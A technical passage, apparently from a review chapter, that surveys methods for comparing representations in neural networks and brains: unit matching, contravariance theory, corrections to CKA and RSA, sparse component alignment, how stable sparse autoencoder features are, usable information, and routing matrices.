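The strictest approach pairs each unit in one network with a different unit in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize the average correlation. Network 1 then scores 0.71 with Network 2, 1 with Network 3 and 0.5 with Network 4. In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared units across separately trained image networks in work on what they called convergent learning. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) recount in *Contravariance Theory* that some features matched individually, while others matched only as small shared subspaces whose axes differed between networks.

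Two layers of 64 units can be matched one-to-one in about 10⁸⁹ ways, too many to try. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) explain how to avoid this search by treating the matching as a transport problem. Each unit in X is a warehouse holding one load, and each unit in Y is a shop that needs one load. Shipping a load from warehouse i to shop j costs ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², the squared distance between the two units' responses across all inputs. Warehouses may split their loads, but there is always a cheapest plan in which none do. That plan gives the best one-to-one matching, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

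One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams's soft matching removes this restriction by giving each of X's Nₓ units 1/Nₓ of the goods and letting each of Y's Nᵧ units receive 1/Nᵧ:

soft matching score = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i sends to unit j. The corresponding distance is a true metric.

A simpler alternative pairs every unit with its best partner, even if that partner has already been used, but this favours wide networks. Suppose a fifth network has three units, a, b and ab. Best-partner matching gives Networks 1 and 4 a perfect score with it, although they score only 0.5 with each other. Soft matching gives each of them 0.67 with the fifth network. Each of Network 1's units holds half the goods, but its exact counterpart has room for only a third, so the remaining sixth has to go to ab, which is uncorrelated with it.

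### Are the axes arbitrary?

Matching units would be pointless if each network's features lay along random axes. But training may favour some axes over others because, as Khosla and Williams point out, a network applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately. The most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so rotating the values before this step changes which of them become zero. Without the nonlinearity, the next layer's weights could undo any rotation.

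The first layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has many units that detect edges at particular orientations. When Khosla and Williams randomly rotated the layer's 64 filters, the edge detectors largely disappeared. CKA, CCA and Procrustes would still score the two versions as identical.

Filters in deeper layers are harder to interpret by eye, so Khosla and Williams compared pairs of trained networks while gradually rotating one network's hidden states. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, for networks with different random starting weights, different architectures and different training images. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them should not have lowered the score. The networks' axes therefore match more than chance would predict, though the result doesn't mean that most units have a close counterpart.

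### Contravariance Theory: when must units match?

Yamins and Nayebi try to explain this agreement mathematically. They start from what Cao and Yamins called contravariance, the idea that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so their solutions should be more alike.

The theory compares two networks, A and B, at the weighted sums z that each layer computes before its nonlinearity. It distinguishes two kinds of match:

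- In weak alignment, one affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) converts A's values into B's for every input: z_B = T z_A + c. The matrix T must not merge different points.
- In strong alignment, the units themselves match. With ReLUs, each of B's units equals one of A's units multiplied by a nonzero constant.

Networks 1 and 2 are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned, whereas Networks 1 and 3 are both.

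The main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses at the earlier layer must have a strongly aligned counterpart in the other network. To see why, suppose that the table for Networks 1 and 2 lists their values before a ReLU. After the ReLU, Network 1 still gives the four drawings four different states: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Network 2 gives the red square and the blue square the same state, (0, 0), and no map can separate them again. The two networks were weakly aligned before the ReLU, but they no longer are after it because their axes didn't match.

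The proof applies the same idea to inputs that fill a continuous region:

1. A ReLU puts a crease in the next layer's response wherever its unit's value crosses zero.
2. An affine map can tilt or stretch the response, but it can't remove a crease or add one.
3. If the networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, their creases must therefore lie in the same places.
4. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the units that made the creases match up to scale.

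A unit counts as used only if its value crosses zero as the inputs vary and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. Let m be the smallest number of used units that a network of the same architecture needs to solve the task to the required accuracy, and let d be the number of units in A's layer. Then at least m/d of A's units have an exact match. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60, at least 60% of the units have an exact match.

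A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the final layer being compared. In networks without redundant units, strong alignment then spreads backwards layer by layer, except for certain weights that would almost never be drawn at random. Trained weights aren't drawn at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training could favour these exceptions.

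Real networks align only approximately. A further theorem subtracts an error term from m/d to allow for this, but the term contains a constant that nobody has calculated, so we can't yet use the theorem to predict how many units should match in a given pair of networks. The value of m/d is also unknown. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is probably moderate or high in trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, and suggest measuring it by pruning units or narrowing layers.

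Their main text uses only published experiments. In the most relevant of these, Thobani and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet-like networks with different starting weights. Linear maps between the networks worked well before each nonlinearity, worse after it, and well again at the next layer. We would expect this pattern if the nonlinearities matter and the next layer discards much of what differs between the networks.

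Vision transformers are a harder case, because Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found no preferred axes in them. Yamins and Nayebi respond that the earlier test examined the wrong part of the network, the residual stream. This is the running total that skip connections carry through the network, and each layer adds its output to it. The theory doesn't predict matching axes there, because no unit-by-unit nonlinearity acts directly on that total. The hidden units inside each feed-forward block are a better test, because the theory predicts matching axes among them.

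### Redundant features can dominate RSA and CKA

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the search for the right metric is "a bit moot", since on hard tasks weak alignment comes with strong alignment. But they make an exception for RSA and CKA in their usual form. Their analysis builds on Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), who showed in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that many changes to a network's weights add, duplicate or rescale features in its hidden states without changing its function.

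If we replace Network 1's shape unit with nine copies and divide its outgoing weight equally among them, the output stays the same. The nine copies contribute as much to the dot products between drawings as a single unit of 3a would, so the new network gets the same scores against Network 1 as Network 3 does, 0.78 on linear CKA and 0.59 on RSA. Adding a third unit to the original Network 1 can lower CKA more than this, even if the next layer ignores that unit. If the unit equals 10ab, CKA with the original falls to about 0.01.

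In general, the table of dot products is a sum of two parts:

Σⱼ γⱼ fⱼfⱼᵀ + Σₖ ηₖ uₖuₖᵀ

Each f is the column of responses for a feature that the task needs, and each u is the column for a redundant feature. The positive weights γ and η depend on how strongly each feature varies and how many copies of it there are. The task doesn't fix these weights, so the redundant features can outweigh the needed ones.

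Yamins and Nayebi's simplest correction drops the redundant features, merges the copies and gives each remaining feature the same overall size:

corrected table = (1/m) Σⱼ fⱼfⱼᵀ / ‖fⱼ‖², where m is now the number of remaining features

Under the theory's assumptions, weakly aligned networks provably have identical corrected tables. An alternative correction weights each feature by how strongly the next layer reads it relative to how hard it is to produce, which emphasizes the features that matter more to the computation.

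Both corrections require the analyst to know which features are redundant. We can find this out from an artificial network's weights, but a brain recording doesn't include weights. Recording from too many neurons of one kind has much the same effect as duplicating a feature. Even a perfect corrected score doesn't guarantee that the units match. Networks 1 and 2 would score 1, because their units all have the same overall size and the rotation leaves the corrected table unchanged.

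### Sparse components in the human visual system

Brain scans add another difficulty because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) therefore introduces Sparse Component Alignment (SCA), a method for finding features shared across voxels instead of matching voxels with units.

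The method starts from a table D of responses, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel or unit, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

D ≈ RW

R holds each component's response to each image, and W holds each component's weight in each voxel. All entries must be zero or positive, and the fitting procedure favours tables in which most entries are small. Unlike principal components, these components change when someone rotates the data, because a rotation generally mixes positive and negative values.

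Marvi and colleagues fitted 20 components and repeated the fit 50 times. In each fit, they scored each pair of images 1 if both images produced their strongest response in the same component, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over the fits to get a table of how often each pair shares a dominant component. The SCA score is the correlation between two systems' tables.

The brain data came from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans made while people looked at photographs. Marvi and colleagues examined three visual pathways: the ventral stream, associated with recognising objects; the lateral stream, associated with motion and social perception; and the dorsal stream, associated with visually guided action. The ventral stream had components for faces, scenes, bodies, food and text. The lateral stream had components for group interactions, implied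 motion, hand actions, scenes and objects within reach. The most consistent dorsal components responded to scenes and implied motion. People's ratings of the images supported these labels to varying degrees, with correlations from 0.80 for ventral faces to 0.30 for lateral scenes.

They then compared the streams with seven image networks, including AlexNet:

| Comparison with AlexNet | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
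|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear prediction, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA, trained network | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained network | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction doesn't favour the ventral stream, while RSA favours it somewhat. SCA separates the streams most clearly, with lateral and dorsal scores close to those of an untrained network. Khosla and Williams had found a similar preference for the ventral stream with soft matching.

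Marvi and colleagues conclude that image networks and the ventral stream have similar tuning. But when they matched components one to one, they found only modest similarity in all three streams. The high ventral SCA score therefore shows that the two systems sort images into similar groups, which is weaker evidence than finding the same components in both. They also used still photographs, which may not suit pathways that process movement and action.

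### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for features among directions instead of units. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's hidden state h from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

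ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The nonlinearity σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and some versions add a penalty on the number or size of active features. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. An autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, might rebuild a hidden state of 768 numbers using 64 active features from a list of 16,384.

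We can't directly compare feature directions from two language models, because their hidden states have different axes and often different lengths. One solution is to run both models on the same text and check whether a feature from one is active on the same words as a feature from the other. Another is to train a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features from both models' hidden states and has a separate decoder for each model. If a feature's decoder column is large for both models, both use the feature. If the column is close to zero for one model, the feature belongs mainly to the other.

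*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a related design, with a single autoencoder trained in a space shared by several language models. The training data were 400,000 hidden states from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. The autoencoder left 13% to 15% of the variance in these models' shared-space states unexplained, and 11% for OLMo, which was left out of its training. The paper also compares the lists of inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. Across 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.57, measured as the number of inputs in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 100 inputs with that overlap would share about 73.

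This is good evidence that some features recur across models. But the 590 candidates are less than 2% of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, so we can't infer from them what share of all features recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Lan and colleagues, which found that autoencoder features from different language models span similar spaces. Two sets of features can do this without the individual features matching.

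### Do the features recur within one model?

Before asking how many features two models share, we need to know how many features two autoencoders trained on the same model would share. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds when they used larger autoencoders of a newer type.

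One study trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. It then matched their features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

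Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So even a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in another run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each feature reappears across training runs, using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of them. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

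These percentages depend partly on the type of autoencoder. The main experiment used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. An older type with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones at a similar level of sparsity, but it reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

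Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by building artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a given feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A plane has only two independent directions, so there are many ways to divide it into 20 features, and each run divided it differently. This probably explains some of the instability in GPT-2, but the experiment can't show that it explains all of it.

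More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed its input nearly as well as the fully trained one, so two autoencoders can perform almost equally well with very few features in common.

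### What this means for universality

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features. If autoencoders trained on two different models share 30% of their features, but two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 42%, the 30% is weaker evidence against universality than it seems on its own. The cross-model figure should be compared with the same-model figure rather than with 100%, and both should be measured with the same type of autoencoder and the same matching rule.

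Paulo and Belrose argue that an autoencoder's features are one useful way to divide up the hidden states, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their results undermine claims of universality that treat a single autoencoder's list as complete. The autoencoders disagree about the same model, so the disagreement must come from the autoencoders and doesn't show that different models lack common features. Claims about stable features or whole subspaces are easier to defend, because we can check that these recur within one model before looking for them in another.

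Some apparent agreement may also come from the method. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably made the match look better. Crosscoders also hide the problem, because they fit a single list of features to both models and leave no second list to compare it with. Training several crosscoders with different seeds would show which shared features recur.

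## Do two networks carry the same information?

Two networks can store the same facts about their inputs in very different features. Information theory can measure how much a hidden state reveals about the input, regardless of how the units store that information.

### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If x takes the value xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), its entropy in bits is

H(x) = −Σᵢ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

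In the running example, the four drawings are equally likely and have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions (is it a circle? is it red?) identify any of them. The mutual information between an input x and a hidden state h is the uncertainty about x that knowing h removes, on average:

I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x | h)

All four networks in the example give each drawing its own hidden state, so h identifies the drawing and each network carries 2 bits of information about it. Mutual information therefore doesn't distinguish Network 1, whose units hold shape (a) and colour (b), from Network 4, whose units hold a and ab.

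The same thing happens in realistic networks. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) considered networks without noise whose nonlinearities always increase, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. For almost any weights, such a network gives every input in a finite dataset a different hidden state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the dataset, whatever the network has learned. For continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. An ordinary ReLU can lose information. When it merged Network 2's two squares earlier, it lowered the mutual information from 2 bits to 1.5.

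Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model with smooth nonlinearities almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set that random starting weights have zero probability of landing in. Some weights separate the prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where it is zero. In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The theorem also holds before training, so by this measure an untrained model carries as much information about its prompt as a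 trained one.

Some earlier studies nevertheless reported that mutual information fell during training. They had estimated it by dividing each unit's range into bins and recording only which bin each value fell in. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true value couldn't have changed. On a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the estimates approached the full 12 bits as the bins got smaller. The binned estimates had fallen because training changed the geometry of the hidden states, moving those of inputs from the same class closer together until they shared bins.

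Adding noise to every unit makes mutual information useful again, because hidden states that lie close together become hard to tell apart. A little noise barely affects accuracy: a digit classifier made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, though it made about 2,200 at 0.5. But the measured information depends on how much noise the analyst adds, and the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of units.

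### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is worthless to anyone who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a class V of permitted readouts:

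1. Each readout f in V takes a hidden state h and assigns a probability, f[h](y), to every possible value of a target y.
2. H_V(y | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](y) that any readout in V can achieve.
3. H_V(y) is the lowest average for readouts that ignore h.
4. The usable information is the difference: I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

If V contains every possible readout, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear readouts, which turn a weighted sum of the units into a probability, the example gives these values in bits:

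| Target | Any readout, all networks | Linear readout, Networks 1–3 | Linear readout, Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (a) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour (b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same or different sign (ab) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Network 1, the two drawings with ab = +1 sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The best linear readout gives each answer a probability of one half.

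Linear predictivity also fits this definition. If the readouts predict a number with Gaussian error of fixed variance, the usable information is R² times the target's variance.

Processing can increase usable information but not mutual information. A layer that converted Network 1's hidden states into Network 4's would raise the linearly usable information about ab from 0 bits to 1 and lower the linearly usable information about colour from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information stayed at 2 bits. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear readouts with bounded inputs and weights, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples.

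However, the analyst has to choose V, and two networks can match for one class of readouts and differ for another. Linear readouts are a common choice because a single unit in the next layer could compute the same weighted sum. Renshaw-Whitman's draft instead uses a kernel version of CCA.

### Information about the task and about the input

Two networks may carry the same information about the answer to a task without carrying the same information about the input. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define both kinds of sameness with conditional mutual information. I(h₂; y | h₁) is the uncertainty about y that h₂ removes for someone who already knows h₁. Two hidden states are functionally similar for a task with answer y if neither adds anything to the other:

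I(h₂; y | h₁) = I(h₁; y | h₂) = 0

They are representationally similar if the same holds with the whole input x in place of y.

Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input, because such an answer can't contain information that the input lacks. Functional similarity doesn't guarantee representational similarity. For example, Network 1 and a network that has only unit a both determine the shape, so they are functionally similar for naming it. But Network 1 also determines the colour, which is 1 bit about the drawing that the other network lacks. Any two networks that discard different irrelevant details can differ in this way.

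Under these strict definitions, all four example networks are representationally similar. Almudévar and Ortega therefore replace mutual information with usable information, which also gives them scores they can compute:

- For functional similarity, they use stitching, which connects the encoder of one network to the decoder of another through a small trained layer. The usable information that h₁ lacks is the extra loss of the stitched network compared with the decoder's original network. Their practical score is the stitched accuracy divided by the original accuracy.
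- For representational similarity, they measure how well one hidden state can reconstruct the other. With a fixed Gaussian error, the score is R².

Each score is the lower of two values, one computed in each direction, so a network that contains everything in a smaller network and more doesn't count as similar to it.

The reconstruction score depends on which maps we allow, and allowing more maps can never lower it. Networks 1 and 3 score 0.8 if we allow only rotation and uniform scaling, and 1 if we allow any linear map.

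Limiting the readouts also means that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on a coarser one only if the permitted class lets us merge answers after the readout. For example, a linear readout with one output per drawing can name the drawing in both Network 1 and Network 4, but a linear readout for colour alone works in Network 1 and fails in Network 4.

Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks with 14 architectures. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other, so a single successful stitch is weak evidence that two layers carry the same information. As the theory predicts, pairs with a reconstruction score near 1 almost always had a functional score above 0.95, but many pairs with low reconstruction scores did too.

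The researchers also used photographs in 100 detailed classes grouped into 20 broader ones. Functional similarity was consistently higher on the broad classes, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training the stitchers. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee this result, because they trained a new linear readout for the broad classes, and linear readouts don't automatically meet the theorem's condition about merging answers.

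Finally, they compared standard measures with the version of their reconstruction score that allows rotation and scaling. Across layers of fully connected networks, the fit had an R² of 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. CKA and RSA approximate the reconstruction score well across a large and varied collection of layers, but they can still mislead for a particular pair. For example, Networks 1 and 4 have a CKA of 0.5 but a reconstruction score of only 0.25. The experiments covered only image classifiers and included no transformers.

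### What CKA and CCA average over

CKA and CCA have an exact interpretation in terms of readouts, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived. They represent a decoding task as a list z of target values, one for each of the N inputs. For a network with centred representation matrix X, they choose readout weights w that maximise

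(1/N) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The objective rewards a linear readout Xw of the first network's hidden states X for matching a target z, and subtracts a penalty that depends on the matrix G. The best readout is K_X z, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/N. For a second network with hidden states Y, the best readout is K_Y z. The dot product of these two readouts, zᵀK_X K_Y z, measures how much the networks agree on this task.

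Harvey and colleagues get a single score by averaging the agreement over many tasks and dividing by the networks' average agreement with themselves. This score is exactly linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the readout's weights, and the mean squared CCA correlation if the penalty is on the size of its output.

The average is over tasks whose target values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs. For example, a task could assign every photograph an independent random number. Two nearly identical photographs would then be no more likely to share a target value than two unrelated ones, unlike in most tasks that networks are trained on.

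For the four drawings, an equal mixture of four tasks satisfies the condition: report a, report b, report ab, or always give the same answer. With a simple penalty on the weights (G equal to the identity matrix), Networks 1 and 4 produce these readouts:

| Task | Network 1's readout | Network 4's readout | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | 4 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | ab | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

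The average agreement is 1. Each network's average agreement with itself is 2, so the normalised score is 0.5, the CKA we calculated earlier. The average doesn't show that the networks agree perfectly on shape and not at all on colour. Agreement on a particular task can be computed as zᵀK_X K_Y z for that task. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which two networks agree most and least.

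Two networks can have a CKA below 1 even when a linear readout can recover the same information from both. A linear readout recovers shape and colour perfectly from both Network 1 and Network 3. Their CKA is below 1 only because, under the penalty on weights, Network 3's shape readout is nine times as strong as its colour readout.

Procrustes distance limits how far the readouts can differ. Suppose we scale each network's hidden states so that their squared values add up to 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance between them, and let D² be the average squared difference between their readouts under the penalty that gives CKA. Harvey and colleagues proved that

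P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

The participation ratio R is roughly the number of directions over which the difference between K_X and K_Y is spread. R is at least 2, so a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average.

The converse can fail when R is large. If two networks each have 100 equally strong directions and share none, their Procrustes distance is 1.41, the maximum, and their CKA is 0, but D² is only 0.02. The readouts barely differ because each network recovers very little of a typical random target. A small average difference between readouts is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless we also know how strong the readouts are.

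### Information that distances don't reflect

A readout can recover a property perfectly even when inputs that share the property lie far apart. In Network 3, a readout can recover colour perfectly, but grouping the drawings by distance would sort them by shape.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, examined this gap in networks that were still training. Truong treats two checkpoints, or saved copies of a network, as being in the same training state to the extent that they respond alike when their training is disturbed and then continued. The networks were small transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong disturbed their training by tripling the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. The response was the difference in log test loss between the disturbed network and an undisturbed copy after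 500 steps.

The response was a stable property of a checkpoint. Truong repeated the disturbance three times on each of 114 checkpoints from 20 new training runs. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response, and differences between repeats accounted for the rest. At 2,000 steps, the share from differences between checkpoints had fallen to 53%.

Truong then described each checkpoint with 15 numbers that summarised its weights, hidden states and gradients. In runs left out of the fitting, these numbers explained between 9.5% and 17.5% of the within-run variation in the response that the loss and the overall size of the weights did not explain. The analysis included the runs that Truong had used to design it, so it needs independent replication.

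The descriptors did less well at matching checkpoints from different runs. Matching on the descriptors as well as loss and weight size reduced the average difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%. As a control, Truong took the part of the descriptors that loss and weight size couldn't predict and shuffled it between runs. The improvement was at least as large in 30 of 100 shuffles, so the 16.1% reduction is not good evidence that the descriptors identify equivalent checkpoints.

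It isn't good evidence that they can't, either. Truong added an artificial signal to check the test's sensitivity, and the test detected it reliably only at a strength of 0.71. The descriptors' own signal measured 0.09 on the same scale. Truong argues that the test probably didn't fail because it was insensitive, but this applies only to signals at least as strong as the artificial one. The test could have missed a real signal of 0.09.

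### When does a hidden state represent a property?

Neuroscientists usually want more than readable information before they say that a brain region represents something. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence into four kinds. Let s be the property of interest, n some other property and h the neural response:

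- Sensitivity, I(s; h)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes.
- Specificity, I(s; h)/H(h), is the share of the response's variability that the property explains.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n; h | s)/H(h | s), is high if the other property has little effect on the response once s is fixed.
- Functionality, or use, means that later processing relies on the response for its information about the property.

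Network 1's full hidden state has a sensitivity to shape of 1, a specificity of 0.5 and an invariance to colour of 0. Its shape unit alone has a sensitivity and specificity of 1, and doesn't vary with colour. The unit is therefore a better candidate for a representation of shape, even though the full state contains all the information in the unit.

Researchers often estimate sensitivity from how well a decoder performs, which gives only a lower bound. With a linear decoder, they would detect no sensitivity to ab in Network 1, although the true value is 1. For the same reason, a hidden state isn't necessarily more sensitive to shape than to colour just because a decoder recovers shape better.

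The choice of inputs can also mislead. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for a response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that tends to be red when ripe. A response to redness would then look like a response to ripeness. To separate the two, the experimenter needs apples that are green even when ripe. There is a real dispute of this kind about neurons in the parietal cortex that respond to the number of items in view. Some studies found that the response also depended on the items' size, so the neurons may represent a mixture of number and size.

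To say that a network uses information is to make a causal claim, so the strongest evidence comes from changing the response directly. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion, and monkeys then reported seeing motion in that direction more often. Decoding can't replace such an experiment, because later processing may never use the information that a decoder recovers. For example, the two loan-scoring networks described earlier could match on sensitivity, specificity and invariance even though only one of them uses the postcode.

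## Do two networks route inputs to outputs in the same way?

If one copy of Network 1 has a decoder that outputs shape and another copy has a decoder that outputs colour, the two copies still get a perfect score on RSA, CKA, CCA, Procrustes similarity and linear predictivity. Unit matching and mutual information can't distinguish them either, because none of these methods uses the outputs.

Here the outputs reveal the difference. Could two networks match in both their hidden states and their outputs and still route differently? Not on the inputs we compared. Suppose that ψ₁(x) = ψ₂(x) for every input x, and that the outputs also agree. If some input x produces the hidden state h, then

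φ₁(h) = φ₁(ψ₁(x)) = φ₂(ψ₂(x)) = φ₂(h)

so the decoders agree on every hidden state that occurs. The same holds if the hidden states match only after an invertible map A. In that case φ₂(Ah) = φ₁(h), and the decoders differ only by a change of axes.

Comparing routing is therefore useful when the hidden states or the outputs differ and we want to know how. It is also useful when we care about hidden states that none of our inputs produced, such as those that damage to a unit would cause. We have treated each decoder as a whole, so two decoders that agree might still reach the same output through different steps. To check, we would have to cut the networks at a later layer.

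### Communication subspaces in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar question when one brain region sends signals to another: which parts of the sender's activity matter to the receiver? *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* describes a method from Semedo and colleagues that predicts fluctuations in the receiver's neurons from weighted sums of fluctuations in the sender's neurons, and asks how many dimensions the prediction needs. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* gives the calculation, called reduced-rank regression. With S as the table of sender activity and T as the table of receiver activity:

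1. Fit an ordinary regression, B = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀT.
2. Find the principal components of the predicted activity, SB.
3. Keep only the m largest components, Γₘ. The columns of BΓₘ are then the m directions in the sender that best predict the receiver.

If a few directions predict the receiver about as well as the full regression does, they form a "communication subspace". For Network 3 with output a, one direction is enough to do this. The colour unit varies too, but it lies outside the subspace. In a brain, a third region that drives both the sender and the receiver could produce the same pattern, so good prediction doesn't prove that a signal passed between them.

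### The routing matrix

Reduced-rank regression covers only the step from hidden state to output. The routing matrix in Renshaw-Whitman's draft also covers the step from input to hidden state, and describes how the two steps connect. The matrix relies on kernel CCA, which extends CCA from weighted sums to other functions.

The kernel determines which functions we can build. Each function is a weighted sum of similarities to chosen points, and the kernel measures those similarities. If the kernel is the dot product, we get only weighted sums of the units. A Gaussian kernel, whose value shrinks as two points move apart, also gives smooth curved functions.

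With the dot product as the kernel, the whole calculation uses ordinary matrices:

1. Compute the covariances between inputs and hidden units, C_XH, and between hidden units and outputs, C_HY.
2. Whiten both tables:

   E = C_XX^(−1/2) C_XH C_HH^(−1/2)

   D = C_HH^(−1/2) C_HY C_YY^(−1/2)

3. Split each table into modes:

   E = Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼwⱼᵀ

   D = Σₖ τₖ zₖvₖᵀ

4. Compute the routing matrix, Rⱼₖ = wⱼ·zₖ.

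Each encoder mode links a direction uⱼ in the input to a direction wⱼ in the hidden state. Its encoder strength σⱼ is the correlation between them. Each decoder mode links a direction zₖ in the hidden state to a direction vₖ in the output, with decoder strength τₖ. All these directions have length 1. Rⱼₖ is 1 if wⱼ and zₖ are the same direction, and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Multiplying the tables gives a sum over all possible routes from input to output:

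ED = Σⱼₖ σⱼ Rⱼₖ τₖ uⱼvₖᵀ

An encoder mode contributes little to the output if its entries in R are close to zero, even if its strength is large. Discarding mode j adds Σₖ (σⱼRⱼₖτₖ)² to the squared error, so the best modes to keep are not always those with the largest encoder strengths.

According to the draft, ED equals the whitened covariance between input and output whenever everything that reaches the output passes through the hidden state. This also requires a flexible enough kernel. Suppose Network 4, whose hidden state is (a, ab), outputs the colour by multiplying its two units. With the dot product as the kernel, neither unit correlates with the output, so D and ED are both zero, even though the input property b correlates perfectly with the output.

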